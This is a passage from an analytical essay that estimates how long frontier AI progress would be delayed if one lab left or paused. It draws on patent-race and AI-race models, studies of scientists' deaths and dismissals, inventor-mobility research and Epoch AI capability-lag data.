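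Past behaviour can also show whether firms in an industry can adjust their spending. Firms that have cut a project's budget soon after a competitor dropped out clearly can, while firms that have gone on with a half-built factory regardless probably can't. Some firms simply spend a roughly fixed share of their revenue on research. Goettler and Gordon report that this share averaged 11% at Intel and 20% at AMD, and was fairly steady at both. If Intel had kept to its share after taking over AMD's sales at the same prices, it would have spent 11 cents on research for every 20 cents that AMD had been spending. It would have needed higher prices to make up the difference.

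A frontier AI lab has both kinds of cost. It commits to data centres long before it trains a model in them, but it can move researchers and computing time between projects within weeks. If a competitor left without warning, work on data centres already under construction would continue, and total computing power would hardly change at first. The remaining labs could adjust much more when they next decided how many data centres to build. So an estimate for a capability a year away should start from the delay expected if rivals' effort stays fixed, and estimates for capabilities further off should give more weight to rivals' responses and new entrants.

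## Races with a leader, and models of competing AI labs

In the patent race models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, past work brings a firm no closer to success, so nobody can be ahead. But frontier labs can tell roughly who is ahead from each other's releases. Economists who added a visible lead to their models found that firms usually try hardest when they are level, and that a firm far enough behind may give up. So by the time a leader leaves, the rivals who might replace it may already have slowed down or quit.

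### When a small lead is enough

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with a model of two firms whose chance of success rises with experience. Each firm either works at a fixed pace or drops out for good. One firm starts slightly earlier, and the prize would cover one firm's costs but not both firms'.

The follower drops out immediately, however small the leader's head start. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying in worthwhile whatever its rival did. The follower could then expect only losses and would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower never starts.

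This leader may have been easy to replace at the start, even though nobody else is working on the problem now. Suppose its head start was one month. If it had never existed, the other firm would have worked alone at the same pace, and the discovery would have come one month later on average. The delay could be much longer if the leader works alone for two years and then leaves, because its rival has no experience. Even if the rival could come back, which the model doesn't allow, the discovery could arrive up to two years later than it would have. A lab that is thinking of stopping should therefore consider the effect of leaving now, which may be very different from the effect of never having been founded.

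A tiny lead settles the race only if the follower has no way to overtake. In another version of the model, firms learn about each other's progress one period late. Each can take one step a period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. When firms are level near the finish, they take two steps. A firm that is one step behind sometimes takes two, hoping that the leader will take only one. A firm that is two steps behind drops out, and the leader then slows to one step a period because it no longer has a rival.

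In this model, losing a firm from a close race can therefore cause a longer delay than losing a leader that nobody is chasing. Suppose two firms are level with eight steps to go, and the prize is large enough for both to sprint. They finish in four periods. If one leaves, the other slows down and takes eight, a delay of four periods. Now suppose the leader has eight steps to go and its only rival quit two steps further back. The leader takes eight periods. If it leaves and the rival returns, the rival takes ten, a delay of two periods.

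### One rival or two

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which progress is uncertain and firms can vary their effort. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) reaches a similar result by splitting Lee and Wilde's race into two equally difficult stages, research and development, both of which a firm must complete to win.

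Let *p* be a firm's hazard rate in its current stage, c(p) what it spends per month to achieve that rate, W the prize and *r* the discount rate. When both firms are in the final stage, each chooses p so that

c′(p) = W − V, where V = (pW − c(p))/(r + 2p)

As in Lee and Wilde's model, effort depends on the prize minus V, the value of staying in the race. A leader with a rival far behind already has a high V, so it gains relatively little by winning today instead of next month. If the rival catches up, the leader's V falls and the leader has more reason to hurry. The rival speeds up too, since it is now one success away from the prize.

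A firm that falls behind when its rival completes the first stage quits if its fixed costs are high enough. If it stays, it might in theory speed up to match a faster leader, but in Grossman and Shapiro's simulations it never did.

We can see what removing the leader does by solving their equations for one case. Suppose that doubling a firm's speed quadruples its spending, a hazard rate of 10% a month costs 5% of the prize every month, there are no fixed costs, and the discount rate is 1% a month. If two firms are both in the final stage, each works at a hazard rate of 7.0% a month. If only one has reached the final stage, it works at 4.7% and its follower at 2.5%. A firm in the final stage with no rival works at 3.6%.

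Grossman and Shapiro considered only two firms, but their equations extend easily to three. The table gives the expected wait, in months, when a firm in the final stage leaves.

| Rivals of the absent firm | Wait if it stays | Wait if it leaves | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, also in the final stage | 7.2 | 27.9 | 20.7 |
| Two, also in the final stage | 4.1 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| One, still in the first stage | 16.4 | 64.7 | 48.3 |
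| Two, still in the first stage | 13.0 | 30.6 | 17.6 |

When a firm drops out of a race, the delay depends heavily on whether it leaves one rival or two, because a firm with no competitor left works more slowly. Losing a leader whose two rivals are a whole stage behind therefore causes less delay than losing one of two level firms.

The delays are probably too long in the cases where only one firm is left, because they depend on how patient that firm is. With a discount rate of 3% a month, a lone firm in the final stage would take about 19 months instead of 28. A real company may also have reasons to hurry, such as Intel's need to sell upgrades.

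### Followers who don't give up

Laboratory experiments support only part of this theory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired people at random in a simulated patent race and gave some a head start. Average effort was highest among tied players, as the theory predicts.

The theory did worse when Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model in *Racing with uncertainty*. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the followers were far behind. The size of the gap mostly did not affect investment as predicted, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the end, but this may have had little to do with being tied, because players in general invested more as they progressed.

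If companies behave like Zizzo's players, a lab that is well behind will still be working when the leader leaves, and the delay will be shorter than in a model where followers quit. But people playing for small sums may keep going because they enjoy it or dislike losing. A company that needs billions of dollars from investors for its next AI model can't keep going for long on those grounds. The experiments are a reason to doubt that small gaps discourage followers, but they are much weaker evidence about large gaps.

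### Races that can end in disaster

The patent-race models all end with someone winning a prize. In models built for AI, the race can also end in a catastrophe that wipes out everyone's profits. This gives a firm a reason to slow down that a drug company doesn't have.

An early model is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in which teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. The more valuable it is to arrive first, the weaker their incentive to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) added market structure in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. According to Gan's summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. By the same reasoning, if a lab closed and its staff and chips went to its competitors, the industry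 would have the same resources but spend less of them on speed.

Two other models cover one firm's decision to stop. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why such a pause is hard to arrange. In its model, two firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop for good. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and stopping ends any further risk. A firm wants to continue as long as the percentage increase in its profits from the next advance is larger than the added chance of disaster.

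If the firms can see each other stop, they always take the technology at least as far as a firm with no competitor would, and possibly further. Removing one firm at the start therefore doesn't delay anything the other would have built alone, since the other moves at the same speed either way. But capabilities beyond the point where a lone firm would stop might never arrive. How much removing a firm matters depends on how competition affects profits. If a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits by the same percentage however advanced the firm is, a lone firm stops exactly where two competitors would.

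When the risk is high enough relative to the profits from continuing, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other does. If one firm then stops, its rival will soon stop too, provided it notices. If the rival would take too long to notice, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops. So one lab's withdrawal could end the race or hardly affect it, depending on how quickly outsiders can verify that the lab has stopped.

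*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows firms to pause and restart. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. At low risk, the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study has both firms racing. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, and at intermediate risk either can happen.

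Under pacing, the leader pauses once its capabilities are far enough ahead of safety research. The follower races until it catches up, and then both hold back, unless capabilities have already gone well beyond what safety research can handle. Here the leader's pause delays the frontier. Under racing, the follower overtakes the paused leader, so the delay can't be longer than the follower's lag. At intermediate risk, knowing the exact levels of risk and profit isn't enough to predict whether firms will pace or race, because that depends on what each firm believes the other will do. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities, as labs do when they use a model internally before releasing it.

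*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a race of this kind with 338 people. In every round, paired players chose between a safe option that moved them one step and an unsafe option that moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, but a winner who had played unsafely might lose everything, with a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%.

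In the planned comparisons, players took the unsafe option about as often at 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the opponent's previous move. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of going unsafe by about 1.8.

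The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The estimate has the opposite sign for players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent. The finding that players copy their opponents seems more reliable, and it suggests that one lab's restraint might encourage some restraint in its rivals, at least those who can see it.

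### Gan's model of competing labs

Gan's model is the only one of these that gives a time in months for different numbers of AI labs. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI systems can automate machine learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Each lab permanently assigns a share *x* of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. Every lab's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the others do.

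A lab that does less research takes longer, but less than proportionally, because by the time it reaches each level it has more computing power. Its arrival time in months, T, is

T(x) = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x))

with Gan's numbers filled in. At a research share of 50% this gives 18 months, and at 25% it gives 22.

The labs compete for a commercial prize worth Π. Lab *n*'s chance of winning it depends on everyone's arrival times:

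pₙ = e^(−κT(xₙ)) / Σ e^(−κT(xₘ))

The sum covers all the labs, and κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-month lead over a rival raises a lab's odds of beating that rival by about 8%, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. A late lab can still win, for example if customers switch to its model.

The lab chooses x to maximise its payoff:

Uₙ = e^(−ΣH(xₘ)/N) × e^(−rT(xₙ)) × (Πpₙ + B)

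The first factor is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe. H(x) is the total hazard over the takeoff period if every lab chooses the share x, with each of the N labs contributing equally. The second factor discounts later rewards. B is the value a lab keeps even if it loses the contest, as long as there is no catastrophe.

A lab therefore compares what it gains and loses by arriving a month earlier. Let *v* be the hazard added if every lab sped up by a month.

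1. A single lab that hurries adds only v/N, because it contributes one Nth of the hazard.
2. It gains r because its rewards come sooner.
3. It also gains κ(N − 1)π/N because it is more likely to win. Here π = Π/(Π + NB), the prize as a share of everything at stake.
4. At the racing equilibrium, the loss equals the gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives **v = Nr + κ(N − 1)π**.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. Labs delay another month only if doing so removes at least that much hazard, so a higher hurdle generally leads to more research and an earlier arrival.

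The discount rate is 0.25% a month and the prize is worth three times B. With three labs, π is one half and the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Each lab puts 50% of its computing power into research, and they all finish in 18 months. With two labs, π is 0.6 and the hurdle is 0.5% + 4.5%, or 5% a month. Each lab's research share falls to 11%, and the period lasts 27.7 months. Going from three labs to two therefore seems to delay the final capability by almost ten months.

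Gan also considers a lab that stays in the contest but cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power. Its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. Gan doesn't give their arrival time, but the formula for T(x) gives about 20 months, a delay of two months.

### Two months or ten

A lab nearly stopping should have a similar effect to a lab leaving. The lab that nearly stops would arrive about four years after its rivals and have about a 1% chance of the prize, so the other two are practically in a two-lab race.

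The gap arises mainly from how Gan divides the danger among labs. The comparison between three labs and two keeps the total hazard at a given research share the same, so each of the two labs accounts for half of it instead of a third, making each one and a half times as dangerous. Each therefore has more to fear from its own speed and slows down a lot. When one of three labs nearly stops, the other two remain exactly as dangerous as before.

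Gan gives another version of the racing condition, in which each lab's own hazard stays fixed. The table compares the hurdles calculated from the two formulas.

| Number of labs | Hurdle if total danger is fixed | Hurdle if each lab's danger is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

If each lab's danger is held fixed, the two-lab hurdle is 7.5%. When one lab nearly stops, its two active rivals face almost the same hurdle, so they choose nearly the same research share. The delay shrinks from ten months to about two.

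Two months is the better figure for a lab that leaves, since its departure wouldn't make its competitors' models more dangerous. Gan uses the fixed total to isolate the effect of competition and doesn't claim that it measures how real danger changes with the number of labs. Surprisingly, in the right-hand column, the capability arrives slightly sooner when one of four or five labs is lost, because the loss raises the hurdle for the rest and they do slightly more research.

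In Gan's model, removing a lab causes delay only because its rivals slow down. The three labs would all arrive on the same day, so removing one would cause no delay if the other two kept their research shares. If the removed lab had been two months ahead, losing its lead would add to the delay.

A two-month delay can still come with a large drop in risk. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when all three labs race and 57% when one nearly stops. If the other two had not slowed, the chance would still have fallen to about 61%, because one of the three sources of danger would be almost gone. If danger does add up across labs, this is a problem for Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. But if only the most advanced lab's technology matters, as in *Racing to Ruin*, a lab that stops while its rivals carry on at the same speed doesn't make anyone safer.

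### When the others would speed up

The rivals in Gan's model slow down only because the prize is large. When one lab falls back, each of the others becomes more likely to win. Speed then becomes more useful, because an extra month's lead shifts a lab's chances more when they are near 50% than when they are near 33%. But a lab that is already more likely to win has proportionally less to gain from speed, and more to lose in a catastrophe.

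If one lab cuts its research slightly, the others slow down when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up when it is smaller. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is exactly the value of Π/B in Gan's example, so rivals there barely react to a slight cut. The threshold rises to 8 with four labs and 15 with five.

The payoff function also gives the dividing line for a near-complete stop. With three labs, the two rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than B and speed up if it is worth less. A lab that expects to keep a valuable business whoever wins the race might therefore do more research when a competitor withdraws. Nobody has measured the ratio of the prize to B for real labs, and their executives may not agree on it.

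### Inputs that Gan chose

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would put 50% of their computing power into research and then chose κ to produce that result, so the model can't be evidence that they do. The value of κ is uncertain, and halving or doubling it has a larger effect than removing a lab. With three labs, halving κ gives a research share of 8% and a period of 29.4 months, while doubling it gives the maximum share of 95% and a period of 14.6 months.

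No value of κ makes labs settle on 50% if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%. Gan leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the race, and doesn't let labs change their research share along the way, although a real lab could adjust its share after seeing what happened when a competitor withdrew.

The most doubtful assumption about a lab that closes may be that its computing power disappears with it. Suppose the two remaining labs split its chips equally, giving each 50% more, and both kept their research share at 35%. They would finish in 17.7 months, slightly sooner than if the third lab had stayed.

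## How much one inventor or team matters

When a lab closes, its competitors may get its researchers as well as its chips. How much they would gain depends on whether the lab's results came from individual talent, from teams that had learned to work together, or from the company around them. Economists have tried to separate these factors by studying sudden losses, such as an inventor's early death or a government's dismissal of professors, which they treat as natural experiments because the reasons for the loss are unrelated to how the research was going. Resignations are harder to interpret because scientists may leave a field that has run out of good problems, and its output would have fallen even if they had stayed.

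### Losing a coauthor

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research. They were in roughly the top 5% of their profession, died at 57 on average, and had each published about 139 papers. The study followed 5,267 of their coauthors at US medical schools and compared them with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died. It measured each coauthor's papers per year, giving more weight to papers in often-cited journals.

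After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. Part of this was papers they could no longer write with the star, but their other work fell too. Azoulay and colleagues put the loss at 5 to 8%. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear and showed no sign of recovery. Coauthors may have kept working on the star's last ideas for a while, and many may not have felt the loss until they needed a new grant.

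The losses were larger for coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's and for coauthors of the most heavily cited stars. Missing the star's skills doesn't seem to explain the losses, because the coauthors had last published with the star nine years earlier on average, and those who had worked with the star most often or most recently did not lose significantly more than the rest. Missing the star's connections doesn't seem to explain them either, since coauthors of stars with ties to government funding panels lost no more than others. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas".

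The star's coauthors couldn't replace the star's ideas, but they still kept more than 90% of their output. Someone who had never met the star could have been working on the same problem, and a study of coauthors wouldn't show that.

### Losing a co-inventor

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, did something similar for patents, using US tax records. They found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, and matched each to a living inventor born in the same year with the same number of patent applications. They compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches.

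Eight years after an inventor's death, co-inventors had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they would otherwise have had. They also earned 4% less, or about $7,000 a year. Both gaps grew gradually. The inventors who died had applied for only 2.5 patents each on average, so losing a colleague can do lasting harm even when that colleague isn't a star.

Most of this loss was joint work that could no longer happen. Co-inventors' patents fell by about 9% on average over the years after the death, but patents they produced without the dead inventor fell by only about 3%. The effect was larger when the survivor and the dead inventor had worked together for longer, more recently, or on a larger share of the survivor's patents. Jaravel and colleagues think that partners gradually learn how to work with each other, and that a survivor has to start again with someone new.

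This differs from the superstar study, where the closeness of the collaboration made little difference, and the types of people studied may explain why. Jaravel and colleagues found much larger effects when the inventor who died was in the top 2% by citations, and no measurable loss for survivors who had earned much more than the inventor who died. If AI research works similarly, a lab's best-known researchers may give ideas to people well beyond their own teams, while losing an ordinary engineer mainly affects a few close partners.

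Jaravel and colleagues found that after an inventor died, other inventors at the same company who had never shared a patent with them became slightly more likely to be employed and produced slightly more patents. This may be because the death left them better chances of promotion and a larger share of the company's resources. The study concentrated on firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, where any disruption should be easiest to see.

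So companies seem to replace single inventors fairly well, though coworkers may still depend on each other. A company might be in serious trouble if nobody filled a certain role, yet lose little when the person in that role dies, because it can give the role to someone else.

### Who fills the gap

An MIT press release on the first study, *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), quotes the researchers' guess that when one circle of collaborators shrinks, another "might expand to slowly take its place". *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) tested this with 452 life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. It tracked the small fields in which each scientist had worked, rather than their coauthors, and compared them with the fields of similar scientists who had not died. The fields were defined by an algorithm that groups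 papers by subject, whoever wrote them.

After a star scientist died, their collaborators published far fewer papers in the star's field, while people who had never collaborated with the star published 8.6% more. These additional papers came disproportionately from people who had not worked in the field before, rather than from the star's existing competitors. They drew on different earlier research and were more likely than usual to become highly cited.

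Azoulay and colleagues think these outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Most of the new entry was in fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Entry was weaker where the star's collaborators formed a tight group or held positions that let them limit access to funding and publication.

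"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" concludes that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long", but says this doesn't make them bad for science overall. It compares stars who died at around 61 with stars who carried on, and most stars have made their main contributions by that age. A field that had never had its star might have been much worse off.

The finding is the best evidence that a field can make up for losing a leader, but it may not extend to frontier AI. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to "big science", where research needs so much specialised capital that a few large teams dominate. Most life scientists work in small, fairly independent fields that a newcomer can enter with an ordinary laboratory, whereas a newcomer to frontier AI needs a data centre. Newcomers filled the gap in the life sciences, but they would find it hardest to do so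 in AI, although they might still take up a departed lab's smaller research topics.

### From lost papers to a later date

These studies track papers, patents, citations and earnings, mostly those of people close to the loss. All of these can fall without the field being delayed, and none of the studies measures when a field reached a particular result. For example, a dead inventor's partner may earn less for the rest of his career even if another company produces the same device in the month the pair would have.

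We can use the hazard-rate formula with made-up shares to see how far apart the two can be. Suppose a field is five years from a result on average, and the star supplies 5% of the field's total hazard rate, the star's coauthors 30%, and everyone else 65%.

1. If the star dies and nobody else changes, the total falls to 95% of what it was, and the average delay is 3.2 months.
2. If the coauthors also become 8% slower, the total falls to 92.6% and the delay rises to 4.8 months.
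3. If everyone else becomes 8.6% faster, the total recovers to 98.2% and the delay shrinks to 1.1 months.

A researcher who looked only at the coauthors would find a permanent loss of 8%, but the field as a whole would be about five weeks late. That delay would grow to 3.4 months, even with the outsiders' help, if the coauthors slowed down by 20% in this field, perhaps because some of them moved to other topics.

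The calculation also assumes that the number of papers measures the speed of progress and that everyone is working toward the same result. But the outsiders brought different ideas, so more papers from them might not speed up the development of a particular method the star was working on.

The coauthors' losses took several years to show clearly, and outsiders need time to learn a field, so the first step of the calculation is the most relevant for a result only a year away.

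### People and buildings

An AI lab consists of equipment as well as people, and the history of German science offers a rare chance to compare the effects of losing each. After 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from the universities. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some science departments lost many people and few buildings, and others the reverse.

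Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared how the dismissal of scientists and the bombing of facilities affected what departments published. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced it by 0.05. The departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals persisted. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing others.

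Researchers also published less after the government dismissed one of their coauthors. Jaravel and colleagues report that, in an earlier study by Waldinger, losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. That study found no harm to other researchers at the same university, which matches what happened to the coworkers of inventors who died.

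It's risky to apply the obvious conclusion, that people matter more than equipment, to AI labs. A physicist in the 1930s could do a lot with a blackboard and a modest laboratory, and could borrow space if a bomb hit the building, but training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips. The comparison is also limited to losing a tenth of the people or a tenth of the buildings. An AI lab might work almost as well after losing a tenth of its computing power, but it would have to stop if it lost all of it.

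Most of the dismissed scientists were still alive, and many continued their research in Britain or the United States. A department in Germany could therefore suffer a permanent loss while the world lost much less, or even gained if the scientist found better colleagues abroad. Waldinger's figures cover only German departments, so we can't tell from them which of these happened. They do show that an organisation can fail to replace people who are still available to its competitors.

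### Talent and employers

If most of a researcher's success comes from the employer, rivals will gain little by hiring people from a lab that closes. In *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (2020), Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues tried to separate the inventor's contribution from the firm's. Their data cover 37 years of patents by more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed American companies, according to a summary by NYU Stern, the business school where two of the researchers work.

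Tracking inventors who change employers helps separate the inventor's contribution from the company's. If an inventor produces four patents a year at one company and four a year at the next, while the colleagues she left produce one each, her high output probably comes from her own ability. But if everyone who joins a certain company doubles their output and everyone who leaves it halves theirs, the company is responsible for the difference.

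By this method, inventors' own abilities were 5 to 10 times as important as companies' capabilities in explaining why some inventors produced more than others. In a similar comparison, an early version of the paper, *How Much Do Individuals and Organizations Contribute to Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Hegde and Peeters, 2016), attributed a quarter to a third of the variation in output to differences between individuals and 4 to 15% to differences between firms. More than half of the variation was therefore due to neither, and some of that was presumably luck.

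The method measures how much companies differ from each other, not how much inventors need them, so it doesn't show that a lab's researchers would be almost as productive anywhere else. If every company gave its inventors an equally good laboratory, differences between companies would explain nothing, even if nobody could invent anything without a laboratory. The result is reasonable evidence about a researcher who moves from one frontier lab to another with similar computing power, but weak evidence about one who moves to a university or starts a company with few chips.

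Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues found that highly talented inventors tend to join firms that employ other talented inventors, and that these firms often have weak capabilities of their own. A lab with excellent researchers may therefore be less exceptional as an organisation than its results suggest. If so, its researchers would be more valuable to a rival that hired them.

### Adding up the losses in a lab

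A frontier lab contains many teams, and its departure would remove them all at once. Adding up the effects of individual deaths could overstate or understate the effect of losing the lab.

The output lost when an inventor dies can overstate that inventor's contribution because it counts joint work more than once. Suppose a company has 100 equally productive inventors, each with three close partners there, and one death makes each partner 9% less productive. The death reduces the company's output by 1% directly and by another 0.27% through the partners. Adding up this loss for all 100 inventors gives 127% of the company's output, but their contributions can't total more than 100%.

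The sum of individual losses can also be much too low, because colleagues can fill in for one missing person but not for everybody. Suppose a company has 100 inventors who each produce 1% of its output, none has a close partner, and coworkers take over 80% of a dead inventor's work. Each death then reduces output by 0.2%, and 100 of these losses add up to 20%. But closing the company eliminates all of its output, because no coworkers remain to take over the work. Jaravel and colleagues' finding about coworkers suggests that such replacement is common. For a lab with hundreds of people who know similar methods, the sum is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

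The German dismissals are a better guide here than single deaths, because a department could lose several people at once. The lasting damage suggests that the remaining scientists could not take over the missing work and that universities struggled to hire equally good replacements. But most departments kept most of their staff, so the evidence doesn't show what would happen if a whole department closed.

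How much the field loses when a lab closes depends on more than the lab's output. If two labs are running nearly the same experiments, closing one halves their combined output but perhaps prevents very few discoveries. The superstar studies suggest that the field would lose more if the lab's ideas had helped its competitors, and less if its reputation had discouraged others from trying.

### When the staff survive

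Researchers can go on working after their lab closes, unlike the scientists who died, so corporate bankruptcies are the nearest natural experiment. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Teams often broke up, and inventors who had depended on their teams later produced fewer patents, and those patents had less impact. An earlier draft, *Bankruptcy, Team-specific Human Capital, and Innovation*, found that the quality of inventors' patents fell after a bankruptcy, and fell further when their teams dissolved.

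But many teams stayed together. Inventors who had worked together before were likely to move to the same new employer, and those who did became more productive. Baghai and colleagues conclude that the labour market and buyers who take over parts of failed companies limit the damage.

Jaravel and colleagues also found that teammates can keep working together across different jobs. They took teams that had applied for a patent in 2002 and looked at their members' other patents between 1997 and 2007. About 30% of these included at least one other member of the 2002 team. Among the patents that belonged to a different organisation, the figure was 22%.

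The bankruptcy studies are a somewhat pessimistic guide to how many teams would survive if a leading AI lab chose to close. Bankrupt companies are usually in trouble before they fail, and some of their inventors may already have been losing productivity, whereas rivals would probably compete to hire whole teams from a leading lab. The studies are too optimistic in another respect, because an AI researcher needs much more equipment from a new employer than an inventor in an ordinary industry does. A rival whose chips are already fully in use can't double its research just by doubling its staff.

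We can include these movements in the delay formula. Let *f* be the fraction of the absent lab's hazard rate that reappears at its rivals because they hire its people. The field then loses only s(1 − f) of its total hazard rate, where *s* is the lab's hazard share, and the average delay is:

W × s(1 − f)/(1 − s(1 − f))

The table uses the earlier example of five equal labs and an expected wait of 12 months. The last column also assumes that each remaining lab works 5% more slowly because it can no longer learn from the absent one. The 5% comes from the low end of the losses among stars' coauthors and is only illustrative, since nobody has measured this effect for AI labs.

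| Share of the lab's hazard rate that moves to rivals | Delay if rivals otherwise keep their pace | Delay if rivals also become 5% slower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months | 3.8 months |
| 25% | 2.1 months | 2.8 months |
| 50% | 1.3 months | 2.0 months |
| 75% | 0.6 months | 1.2 months |

Where the staff go affects the delay more here than whether the other labs have to go without the lost lab's ideas. If half of the lab's speed moves to rivals, the delay falls by more than half. Losing the ideas adds less than a month to the delay in any row.

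None of the studies gives a value for f. The comparison of inventors and firms supports a high value if rivals have spare computing power. The bankruptcy studies support a lower one if teams break up, and the evidence that partners need years to learn to work together suggests that broken teams wouldn't recover quickly. Some people might also leave the industry. Guccione and Roldan-Blanco (2026), in *Economic Growth when Knowledge is Concentrated*, found that inventors at American firms facing strong competition are more productive, and that less productive inventors tend to end up in concentrated industries. If losing a lab made the AI market much less competitive, the remaining companies might try less hard to hire its best people. This is a guess based on a pattern across industries, and the effect would matter less if several strong labs remained.

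The right value of f also depends on how the lab leaves. A lab that pauses its frontier work but keeps its researchers belongs in the top row. A lab that closes would start there too, but would move down the table over the following months as its teams found new jobs and learned their new employers' systems.

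## What the record of frontier AI shows

Frontier labs release new models every few weeks and outsiders test them, so for AI we can measure the follower lag directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from dozens of tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

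### Removing one developer at a time

By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead between then and June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. A model's lead can be shorter than the time other companies took to catch up, because developers often break their own records. GPT-5 led for 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, but no other company matched GPT-5 for 103 days.

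To find the follower lags, we need scores for all models, including those that never led. Epoch AI published a table of these scores for models released from 2023 to 13 August 2026. For each record, we can remove every model from the developer that set it and find the first remaining model that scored at least as high.

| Record-setting model | Developer | Days until another developer matched it | Days until another came within one point |
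|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | OpenAI | 352 | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Anthropic | 84 | 47 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | OpenAI | 130 | 130 |
| o1 (December 2024) | OpenAI | 104 | 69 |
| o3 (April 2025) | OpenAI | 216 | 84 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI | 103 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Google | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | OpenAI | 126 | 56 |
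| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | OpenAI | 96 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | OpenAI | 47 | 47 |

The last column is there because an exact match depends on tiny differences. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out 84 days after o3 and scored 0.15 points less, but each score has a margin of error of more than a point either way. o3's lag is 84 days if Grok 4 counts as a match and 216 days if it doesn't. In another edition of Epoch's data, the two models tie. GPT-4's lag may be slightly too long, since the table has no score for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google released three weeks before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4.

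Measuring lags only at record scores also makes followers look slower than they were, because each record is the top of a jump and followers can reach the scores in between sooner. The release of o1 raised the best score from 136.6 to 142.7. The Chinese company DeepSeek got halfway from the old record to the new one 34 days later with its R1 model, though nobody matched o1's score for 104 days. A fairer measure is how much later each score would have first appeared without a given developer, averaged over all the scores. The next table gives this average for scores from GPT-4's up to 157.3, the highest that anyone outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reached by mid-August 2026.

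| Developer removed | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Google | 3 days |
| Anthropic | 3 days |
| OpenAI | 52 days |
| All three | 125 days |

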